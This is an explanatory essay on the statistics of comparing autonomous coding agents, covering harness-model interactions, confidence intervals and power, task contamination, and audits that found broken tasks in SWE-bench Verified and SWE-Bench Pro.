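# Statistical rigour in head-to-head comparisons of autonomous coding agents

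## What is being compared, and the statistical terms needed

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read, edit and run code. A programmer describes a job in words, such as fixing a bug, and the agent works on the code by itself until it stops and returns a change. Companies that sell agents and researchers who study them often claim that one agent beats another, usually based on a benchmark, which is a published set of programming tasks with a fixed scoring method. Each agent attempts every task, and the one that solves more wins. But an agent that attempts the same tasks twice will seldom solve the same ones both times, so a lead of a few points may be luck. The lead may also come from something in the test other than the agents.

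The software around the model is its harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, describe it as the program that controls what the model sees, which tools it can call and when the work continues. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, and the same model can run in more than one. Some writers call the harness a "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for different software, which hands out the tasks and collects the scores.

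A benchmark score measures an agent, meaning one model in one harness, rather than the model alone. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives the example of Claude 3.7, whose score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% when a custom harness replaced the ordinary one. The maintainers of SWE-bench therefore keep a leaderboard for whole systems and a separate "Bash Only" view for comparing models. More precisely, what is tested is a configuration, which is an agent with every setting, version, permission and limit stated.

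### One task, from issue to score

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a short task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error about a variable that had no value yet. The agent receives the text of this report, which programmers call an issue, and a copy of SymPy's code from before the developers fixed the bug.

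What happens next depends on the harness. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes the simple one that the group uses. The model first gets a prompt with the issue, a list of tools and a token budget (a token is a word or a piece of one). It replies with an action, perhaps a command that searches the code for `kernS`. The harness runs the command in a container, a sealed-off Linux environment with the right software installed, and sends back the output. The model might then open the file, reproduce the crash, edit a few lines and try the example again. This loop continues until the model submits its work or exceeds the budget. If it exceeds the budget, Epoch AI takes the code as it then stands. The container has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's later history because it contains the developers' own fix.

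The resulting change to the code is a patch. The scorer, here a program, runs tests the agent has not seen on the patched code. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For this issue, the developers added one line of test code, which checks that `kernS` returns the right expression. Other tests passed before and must still pass, to catch a fix that breaks something else. The attempt succeeds only if all the tests of both kinds pass, with no partial credit.

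A trial is one attempt by one configuration at one task. A run consists of one trial for each task in the set, and its score is the number of tasks solved divided by the number attempted. A rerun repeats a run with nothing changed. A flip occurs when a task passes in one run and fails in another.

### The two benchmarks that recur

SWE-bench Verified consists of bug reports like the one above. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 Python projects. They kept the accepted changes that resolved an issue, touched the tests, and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of these, with three people on each task, and published 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain estimate that about 90% of the 500 would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly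 half come from the web framework Django. The best agents now solve more than 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, citing faulty tests and models that had been trained on the solutions (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The benchmark remains important for the statistics of comparison because Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, used it for 60,000 trials of identical configurations.

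Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of command-line work, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 has a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution that proves the task can be solved. A leaderboard score is the percentage of tasks solved, usually averaged over several runs of the full set, and it applies to a model and harness together, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. The benchmark changes often. Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 74 tasks in seven domains, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, from August 2026, dropped eight of those and repaired 19. A score therefore means little without its version number. For example, the model Fable 5 in Claude Code solved 83.8% of version 2.1 and 33.8% of version 3.0.

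### The statistical terms, on an invented example

Suppose that agents A and B each make one run through the same 100 tasks. A solves 62 and B solves 58.

An agent's pass rate, also written pass@1, is the share of tasks it can be expected to solve in one attempt. The 62% is an estimate of A's pass rate, just as 62 heads in 100 tosses gives an estimate of a coin's chance of landing heads. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. On a task that an agent solves three times in four, pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%, while pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. For a whole benchmark, each measure has to be calculated per task and then averaged. Two agents with the same 62% pass rate can therefore have different values of pass^3, which is 62% for an agent that always solves the same 62 tasks and never the other 38, but 24% for an agent with a 62%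 chance on every task.

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their mean. Suppose A is rerun four times and its five runs score 62, 57, 60, 64 and 57, with a mean of 60. The squared distances of the runs from the mean add up to 38. Dividing that by four, which is one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

The standard error of an estimate is roughly how far the estimate would typically fall from the true value if someone repeated the study many times. For a mean of n independent values, it is the standard deviation divided by √n. A's five-run mean therefore has a standard error of 3.1/√5, or 1.4 points, which applies only to these 100 tasks.

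If the 100 tasks stand for a larger population of similar tasks, their selection adds uncertainty. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider population "generalized accuracy". A single run is enough to compute a standard error for generalized accuracy. Its 100 results are ones and zeros with a standard deviation of √(0.62 × 0.38), about 0.49, and dividing by √100 gives 4.9 points. This is more than the 3.1 points by which A's single runs vary, because it includes variation from the choice of tasks as well as variation between runs.

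B's standard error is also 4.9 points, and the standard error of the gap between them is √(4.9² + 4.9²), or 6.9 points. (This treats the two scores as independent, as if each agent had its own 100 tasks. A paired comparison, which looks at the differences task by task, usually gives a smaller figure.)

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. It is usually approximated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the gap between A and B, the interval is 4 ± 13.6 points, or about −10 to +18. Results of 62 for A and 58 for B are therefore compatible with anything from a fairly large lead for B to a large lead for A.

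The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two agents were equally good. Here it is about 0.56, so equal agents would differ by four points or more in over half of such studies. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the agents are equal. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which in this calculation happens when the 95% interval excludes zero.

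Power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. With a standard error of 6.9 points, only an observed gap above 13.6 points would count as significant. If A is four points better, a study of this design has about a 9% chance of reaching that threshold. Any significant result would show a gap more than three times the true size, and occasionally it would favour B. A non-significant result would provide almost no evidence about whether a difference exists.

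### Where four points can come from

A may be the better agent, but a lucky run could also produce the same two numbers. Suppose that B makes four reruns too, and that its five runs score 58, 61, 59, 63 and 59. B's mean is then 60, the same as A's, and the original gap depended only on which runs happened to come first. Swings of this size are common. Bjarnason and colleagues found differences of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reports a case from her own work in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks. After three runs of each, the lead was 0.0035, with an interval that included zero. One unusually low score for the weaker configuration had produced most of the original gap.

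An agent can also get lucky in the choice of tasks. Suppose half of the 100 tasks involve web code and half numerical code. A solves 40 of the web tasks and 22 of the numerical ones, for a total of 62, while B solves 30 and 28, for a total of 58. At the same rates on a set with 25 web tasks and 75 numerical ones, A would solve 53 and B 57, so B would lead by four points. Rerunning the agents on the original tasks would not reveal this, because the mixture of tasks would stay the same.

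The agents may also have worked under unequal conditions. If A had eight hours for each task and B had one, and six of B's trials ran out of time just short of a working fix, the gap in their scores reflects the time limits. Conditions can also differ unintentionally. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, recall a task in the first version that required downloading a video from YouTube. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might not work the next. Two agents tested a week apart could therefore have faced different problems under the same task name.

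The scorer is the remaining possible source of error. A test may require a function name that the issue never mentions, and so reject a correct fix. If that happened to five of B's patches and none of A's, B solved 63 tasks, one more than A. Faults that affect both agents equally distort a comparison less, but they can still change the size of the gap. If 20 of the 100 tasks are impossible for anyone, the agents solved 62 and 58 of the remaining 80, and the gap on those is five percentage points instead of four.

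### Random and systematic error

Luck in the run and luck in the draw of tasks are random errors. They push the result up in one study and down in the next, and they average out as data accumulate. The standard error falls only with the square root of the number of observations, so using 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the 6.9 points to about 3.5. Rerunning the same tasks reduces the error from luck in the run, but only adding tasks reduces the error from the draw of tasks.

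Unequal time limits and faulty tests are systematic errors. They bias results in the same direction every time, so a larger study does not correct them. A skewed choice of tasks is also a systematic error when the source itself is skewed. For example, drawing more tasks from a collection of web projects will not show how agents handle numerical code. Jarmak similarly notes that reruns can narrow the uncertainty around an estimate for the wrong population.

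A confidence interval like the one computed above covers only random error. If the agents had unequal time limits, ten thousand trials would give a very narrow interval around a biased result, and the narrowness would make the mistake more convincing. The sections on choosing tasks, freezing the environment, equalising permissions and scoring deal with systematic error. The sections on reruns, sample size and intervals deal with random error, and their calculations are only worth doing once the set-up is sound.

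## Deciding what the comparison will claim

The right design for a comparison depends on the claim it has to support. "A beats B" might mean that A's model is stronger, that A's harness gets more out of the same model, or that a customer should buy A. It might apply only to the tasks in the test, or to programming work in general. Evaluators should write down the claim before the first run, because otherwise they can choose whichever meaning suits them best after seeing the scores.

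### Model, harness or product

An evaluator compares two models by running both in the same harness, and compares two harnesses by running the same model in both. When comparing products, the evaluator runs each maker's model in the harness that the maker ships, so both the model and the harness differ. The result shows a buyer which product did better, but not whether the model or the harness was responsible.

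A less obvious limit of keeping the harness fixed is that the result may hold only in that harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four general-purpose harnesses on three benchmarks. The table shows the results for two of the models in two of the harnesses, OpenHands and PI, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| | OpenHands | PI | PI minus OpenHands |
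|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | −27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | +11.1 |
| Claude minus GPT | +7.9 | −30.2 | −38.1 |

The number in the bottom right corner is the interaction, which measures how much the gap between the models changes with the harness. It is −30.2 − 7.9 = −27.0 − 11.1 = −38.1. If each harness added the same amount to every model, the interaction would be zero. On a larger grid, every cell has its own interaction term. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and seven harnesses, computes each term by subtracting the row and column means from the cell's score and adding back the mean of the whole grid. In the small table, each term calculated this way is plus or minus 9.5 points.

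With an interaction this large, there is no single answer to how much of a product's performance comes from its model. Suppose one company sold Claude in OpenHands and another sold GPT in PI. The GPT product would score 3.2 points higher. If we start with the Claude product and change the model first, the score falls by 7.9 points, then rises by 11.1 when we change the harness. If we change the harness first, the score falls by 27.0 points, then rises by 30.2 when we change the model. The effect attributed to the model is therefore either a loss of 7.9 points or a gain of 30.2, depending on the order of the changes.

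Each cell in the table is a single run. If the four cells are treated as independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 12 points and a 95% interval of 14 to 62 points in magnitude. The true interaction is probably towards the lower end, because these two harnesses showed the biggest swing of the four harnesses. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, with an interval from about −9 to +25 points. So there is good evidence that the gap between the models depends on the harness, but little that Claude is really ahead in OpenHands.

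The run records suggest where such interactions come from. PI sets no default time limit on shell commands, and 34 of its runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck in a command that never returned. GPT sets its own limits on most commands, so it rarely needs one from the harness. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.

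### How much the harness matters

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, wrote down predictions before looking for an interaction. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants rather than coding agents. Its questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One harness was a plain loop of reasoning and acting, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before doing anything else.

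Starace predicted that the choice of harness would change at least one model's score by ten points or more at GAIA's easiest level, and it changed Claude Haiku 4.5's by 23. A second prediction, that stronger models would depend less on the harness, failed. At the next level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. A test rejected the hypothesis that the harnesses had the same effect on every model (p < 0.0001).

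The size of the effect is less certain. The 28-point difference for Opus excludes attempts that ran into a software fault on Anthropic's side, and counting those as failures halves it to 14 points. The plain loop also had a web browser instead of a search tool and had no text editor, so its low score reflects the tools as well as the loop.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, that among the best models the harness often matters more than the model. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. They also compared the order of each pair of models between each pair of harnesses, and it changed in six of the nine comparisons.

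The design partly explains this result. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, and one of their harnesses was a deliberately bare version with no retries and no compression of old context. The reversals involve gaps of 0.5 to 5 points, reported without intervals. If the order of the models were random in each harness, an average of 4.5 of the nine checks would show a reversal. The experiment shows that a ranking of closely matched models can depend on the harness, but it cannot show that harnesses generally matter more than models.

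Coding studies that use ready-made harnesses tend to find smaller differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses, with one trial for each of 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, pass rates differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points. The largest gap was with MiniMax M2.5, which passed 38% of tasks in Goose and 46% in OpenCode. The interval for that gap ran from zero to 18 points in OpenCode's favour. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the same two harnesses were two points apart. The gap between harnesses therefore changed by six points from one model to the other, and 50 tasks are far too few to distinguish an interaction of that size from chance.

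Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the common belief that a model works best in its maker's harness. The tasks were private, so that models would not have seen the answers in training. On 80 tasks with two attempts each, Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a neutral harness. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The intervals for the difference (maker's harness minus deepagents) were −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus 4.8 and −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so either harness could still have a useful advantage with each model.

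Outside ordinary coding, the results vary. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that three models ranked in the same order in three harness settings on AI research tasks. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), where agents organise scattered information, harnesses changed scores by between −0.7 and +0.6 points on average, while the models were up to 27.2 points apart. But *OfficePrism* (2026) reports that the best and worst of five harnesses were typically 8.6 points apart for the same model on office tasks. Some of that spread would appear even if all five were equally good, because noise alone would separate their scores.

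These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an average over models can hide large effects in opposite directions. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that changing the harness altered about as many task results as a rerun, yet OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Mature harnesses probably differ by a few points in most cases, though occasional pairings of harness and model do much better or worse. A 20-point gap between models will usually remain after a change of harness, but a three-point gap may well disappear or reverse.

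A harness can also score badly because of how the evaluator connected it to the benchmark. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the harness OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 tasks. It solved 19.3% with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.) The minimal adapter required the model to write its patch as text in an exact format, and 69% of the patches would not apply to the code. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark software produced the patch. The adapter, rather than OpenClaw's ability to fix bugs, accounts for almost all of the 52-point difference.

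Zheng and colleagues found an interaction between harness and model even with all harnesses properly connected. ZeroClaw beat nanobot by 58.3% to 52.5% with Qwen 3.6-flash but lost to it by 76.1% to 79.6% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each figure is the mean of three runs. Hermes Agent came first with all three models in the study, so some harness rankings carry over from one model to another.

### A standard harness or each maker's own

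The main argument for a standard harness is that it removes differences between harnesses as an explanation for the result. If one laboratory tests its model in a harness it has spent months tuning, and another uses a simple loop, the gap between their scores partly reflects the tuning. A shared harness gives the models the same tools and instructions, and makes the test easier for other people to repeat. Zhang and colleagues accept a shared harness as one valid way to compare models, provided the evaluator names the harness.

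But no harness is neutral. In the table above, Claude leads if the standard is OpenHands, and GPT leads if it is PI. Training can also make a model dependent on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. A standard harness can therefore lower a model's score because the model was trained on a different one.

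Each maker's own harness is the obvious choice for a claim about products, because people actually use the model there and the maker has had both the knowledge and the motive to make the two fit. It is a less reliable way to find each model's best performance. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two of their benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it was 7.9 points behind OpenHands. Codex was never GPT's best harness. These comparisons are a little unfair to the makers, because each maker's harness had to beat the best of four rivals in a single run, and the highest of four scores is partly due to luck.

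The best design for a claim about models is to run both in at least two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues recommend a two-by-two grid as the minimum, with the environment, scorer, stopping rules and task order held constant. The claim is stronger if the models rank the same in each harness, although two harnesses are still a small sample of those in use. If the budget covers only one harness, the claim should name it, as in "in OpenHands, model A solves more tasks than model B". An evaluator who wants to give each model its best harness should choose it on a separate set of tasks, so that a lucky run doesn't influence both the choice and the score.

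### These tasks or the wider kind of work

The claim also has to specify which tasks it covers, because two models can differ significantly in what NIST calls benchmark accuracy but not in what it calls generalized accuracy.

Suppose agents A and B each get the same result every time they attempt a given task. Both solve 50 of the 100 tasks, only A solves another 12, only B solves another 8, and neither solves the remaining 30. A scores 62 and B scores 58, and A's four-point lead on these tasks will be the same in every rerun. But if the tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, another sample could contain a different number of tasks that only A or only B solves. The standard error of the gap is then about 4.5 points and the 95% interval runs from −5 to +13, so B may well be better on the pool as a whole.

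In general, with n tasks and m runs of each agent, the variance of the measured gap (the square of its standard error) is roughly

W/(nm) + D/n.

W is the variance between attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks and summed over the two agents. D is the variance across tasks of the true gap between the agents. The variance of the measured gap is W/(nm) if the claim is only about these tasks, but a claim about the wider kind of work must also include D/n, which does not depend on m. In the example, W is zero and D is about 0.2.

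The narrow claim is sometimes enough. A company with 300 old programs to convert can test two agents on all 300, so it has no wider population to generalise to. The same goes for a developer checking whether a new release breaks anything in a fixed test set. But most published claims are about "coding" or "software engineering", and readers want to know how the agents will do on their own work. Zhang and colleagues' two runs agreed to within one point in every cell, so the reversals they found may be real for those 100 tasks, but another 100 tasks could easily produce a different pattern.

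The wider claim should also name the population of tasks, since the mix can determine the winner. In Arjmandi's experiment, Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points worse than the neutral one on 61 tasks from company codebases and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. The overall difference, weighted by the number of tasks, was −1.25 points. The full collection has 179 codebase tasks and 77 contest problems, and in those proportions the same two effects would average +0.8. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the data and treats the result as a pattern for another study to test. The intervals for both groups are wide, but the example shows that an overall average may describe neither kind of work well.

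Arjmandi's selection of the 80 tasks also limits the claim. In a first pass over all 256 tasks, the two agents, each in its maker's harness, got different results on 24, and all 24 went into the final set. They make up 30% of the final set but 9% of the full collection. This is a sensible way to find differences, but the formula above assumes a random sample, and the 80 tasks are not one.

### The outcome

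The pass rate is the natural choice when an agent gets one attempt and someone then uses or discards the result. Pass@k suits a developer who asks for several patches and can reliably pick out one that works, for example by running a good set of tests. Without such a check, a high pass@5 has little practical value, because the developer can't reliably tell which of the five patches is correct. Pass^k is better for work that runs unattended, where even one failure in ten runs does damage.

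The choice can change which agent comes out ahead. For GPT-5.5, Arjmandi found that OpenAI's harness solved 61.0% of tasks at least once in two attempts, compared with 57.1% for the neutral harness. The neutral harness led on tasks solved in both attempts, by 48.1% to 46.8%. These leads are only three tasks and one task out of 77, so neither means much, but either could have been reported as the main result.

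A continuous measure of quality gives credit for partial success. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness on 169 tasks, with very little room for context. The better configuration raised the average share of failing tests that the agent fixed from 28% to 49%, and the number of tasks solved completely from 43 (25%) to 72 (43%). Partial credit can reveal progress on tasks too hard for either agent to finish, but it can also reward work that nobody would accept, since a patch that fixes half of a bug may be worth nothing.

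Cost per solved task is the total spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. In Li and colleagues' runs on Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness. It solved 60% of the tasks in PI and 52% in DeepSeek Harness, so each solved task cost about $7.70 and $38, respectively. Vats and Golev found a larger difference in token use. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task and Goose used 28,000, while their pass rates were 50% and 48%. They argue, mainly from this difference, that evaluators should compare whole pairs of model and harness. The costs may not differ by the same factor of 40, because providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. After correcting an accounting error, Arjmandi estimated that Opus 4.8 cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task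 in the neutral harness.

The definition of success needs the same care. Arjmandi's software stopped agents after 20 minutes and scored whatever patch existed. With Opus 4.8, the neutral harness ran out of time in 32 of 160 trials but had produced a correct patch in 11 of them. Anthropic's harness ran out of time once, without a correct patch. If a time-out had counted as a failure, as one planning document said it would, the neutral harness would have dropped from 50% to 43%. Anthropic's harness would then have led by almost six points instead of trailing by one.

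The comparison should have one main outcome and report the others as secondary results. If two equally good agents are compared on five independent outcomes, each tested at the usual 0.05 threshold, there is a 23% chance of at least one significant difference. Outcomes measured in the same trials are correlated, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

### The smallest difference that matters

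A real difference between two agents can be too small to act on, so the evaluator should decide in advance how large a gap would change the choice between them. Suppose that a team gives its agent 500 issues a month and that each failure takes an engineer an hour to fix. Each additional point in the pass rate then saves five hours a month. If agent A costs more than agent B by the equivalent of 15 engineer hours a month, A's pass rate has to be more than three points higher to justify the expense. For a team with 50 issues a month, the gap would have to be more than 30 points.

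The next decision is whether to try to show that one agent leads or that no important difference exists. Showing a lead requires the interval for the gap to exclude zero. Showing that A is better by enough to matter is harder, because the whole interval must lie above the smallest difference that matters. Showing that no important difference exists requires the whole interval to lie between that difference in A's favour and the same difference in B's favour. Liu and Han used limits of 2, 3 and 5 points for this last test.

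The second aim requires a precise estimate, because failing to find a lead does not show that a cheap agent is as good as an expensive one. Arjmandi's interval for Opus 4.8, from −10.0 to +7.5 points, includes zero but also differences that most buyers would care about. Arjmandi says that such intervals do not establish that the harnesses are equivalent.

A finished claim might read: "On new bug reports from Python web projects, with one attempt and one hour per task, agent A as sold solves more than agent B as sold, and a gap of under three points would not affect our choice." Plans change once the work starts, and the record should show how. Starace's paper lists its departures from the registered plan, including the models' reasoning mode, which was on in the plan and off in the runs. Arjmandi's plan did not settle which statistical tests were the main ones. Arjmandi first corrected for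 seven tests, then changed to four after a review, with the results already known. The change lowered the adjusted p-value for the split between codebase and contest tasks from 0.10 to 0.013.

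## Choosing tasks that are unseen, solvable and hard enough

A claim about new bug reports needs tasks that are new to both agents. Most public benchmarks reuse issues that developers closed years ago. Half of SWE-bench Verified dates from 2020 or earlier, as Brand and Denain note, and every task comes from a public repository, the online store of a project's code and its history. AI companies train models on such repositories, so a model may have read the issue, the discussion and the developers' fix long before the test. This is the main form of contamination. (An agent can also look up the fix during a trial, if its permissions allow it.)

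Each task should also be solvable, meaning that a correct patch passes its tests, and hard enough that at least one of the agents sometimes fails. Faulty tasks and very easy ones cost as much to run as other tasks and add almost nothing to the comparison.

### How to detect exposure in training

A model can benefit from having a patch in its training data even if it can't reproduce the whole patch. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

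The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a task is to ask it for the answer. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, and gave it the developers' fix so that it could recognise a match. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of at least some tasks. For one Django task, Gemini gave the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change from the task's ID alone. Such recall proves that the model has seen the task, but it doesn't show how many extra tasks the model solves as a result. Failure to recall is only weak evidence that a task is unseen, since a model may use what it has learned without being able to recite it.

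Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, without any code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified, 59% of newer issues from the same projects and 55% of issues from other popular Python projects. When issues that name the file were excluded, it was still right on 70% of Verified and 47% of issues from the other projects. The comparison sets are essential because a good programmer can often guess where a bug is without seeing the code.

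Liang and colleagues also gave eight models the lines just before each fix and had them continue the code. The share of tasks with at least one exact match ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Exposure therefore seems to differ a lot between models, although this test had no comparison set, and a stronger model may guess short fixes correctly more often.

A before-and-after test splits the tasks at the model's training cut-off, the date on which its training data end. A lower score on the later tasks suggests contamination, but those tasks may just be harder. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents fixed 65.9% of bugs reported more than four years before the model's release, but only 46.7% of those reported in the last year before it. The models may have seen more about the older bugs, or those bugs may be easier. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026), by contrast,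 GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on LLVM compiler bugs fixed after the models' release, perhaps because fewer of the later bugs were difficult.

Control models can separate the two explanations. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) uses dated programming-contest problems to compare the change in one model's pass rate at its training cut-off with the change over the same dates for control models, which could have trained on all of the problems. If the problems became harder, the control models' scores should fall too. The pass rate of one version of DeepSeek-V3 fell about 5 points more than the control models' did, with an interval from −1 to +12. Larger differences appeared at other dates, so the paper does not count this as a detection.

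An evaluator can also rewrite old tasks so that the bug stays the same but the code looks unfamiliar. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code around each bug. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They kept a rewritten version only if the old tests still passed and the bug remained. On SWE-bench Verified, the pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording the issue caused almost none.

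To check that the rewriting had not made the tasks harder in themselves, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) before the rewriting and 19 after. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its solved tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportion here would have been only four or five tasks. The fall on the old tasks is also hard to interpret, because renaming takes away both the model's memory of old Django fixes, which is useless to a customer, and its knowledge of how Django is organised, which is useful to anyone who works with it.

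### False leads and compressed gaps

Contamination matters in a comparison mainly when it helps one agent more than the other. Suppose agents A and B each solve half of the tasks they have never seen, but A remembers the fixes for 10% of the set and always solves those. A then scores 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55% and B scores 50%. The five-point lead comes entirely from memory, and a larger study would not correct this systematic error.

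Now suppose A is better, solving 55% of unseen tasks to B's 50%, and both agents have memorised the solutions to the same 10% of the tasks. They score 59.5% and 55%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. In general, if both have memorised a share c of the tasks, the gap is multiplied by 1 − c. Equal contamination inflates both scores and narrows the gap between them, but it does not reverse their order.

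Two sets of results show what unequal contamination might look like. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev et al., 2025) tested two versions of DeepSeek-V3. The March 2025 version scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified, against 35.2% for the December 2024 version, but on new tasks from March and April 2025 it scored 21.3% against 21.9%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on the original tasks, against 44.6% for GPT 5.1, but 35.6% against 36.2% on the rewritten ones. Neither reversal is conclusive, because the reversed gaps are under one point. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 also still led by 2.6 points on tasks from January 2025.

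Contamination is less of a threat when comparing two harnesses with the same model, because anything the model has memorised is available to both. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated leaderboard scores after removing tasks that it classed as contaminated. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages, scores fell by up to 55.9% of their original value, but the falls differed by at most 3.3 percentage points between harnesses with the same model. However, Badertdinov and colleagues point out that developers often tune harnesses on SWE-bench tasks, so a harness can also be fitted to the benchmark.

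### OpenAI's two audits

The audit that led OpenAI to drop SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, and the full share may be higher because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated a fault rate of 5 to 10%, after checking 40 of the tasks that the top five agents on the leaderboard all failed.

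OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, had designed to be much harder. In eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited these tasks as well and published the results in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the 286:

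- AI agents investigated each task, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the pipeline's analysis. They classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. But the estimate also depends on how strict the reviewer is. A separate audit of the full set, described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%.

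OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests check for details that are missing from the instructions. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task import a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that fixes the bug with a function of any other name fails. Underspecified prompts leave out whole requirements. In a SymPy task, for example, the developers' change fixed three issues and the tests check all three, but the agent sees only one. Misleading prompts describe the wrong behaviour. In one task reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space but the test required two.

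Low-coverage tests have the opposite effect and let incomplete work pass. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent has to add a cache, but a cache that never stores anything would pass the tests. OpenAI's reviewers also disagreed most about low coverage. The engineers chose it as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the pipeline.

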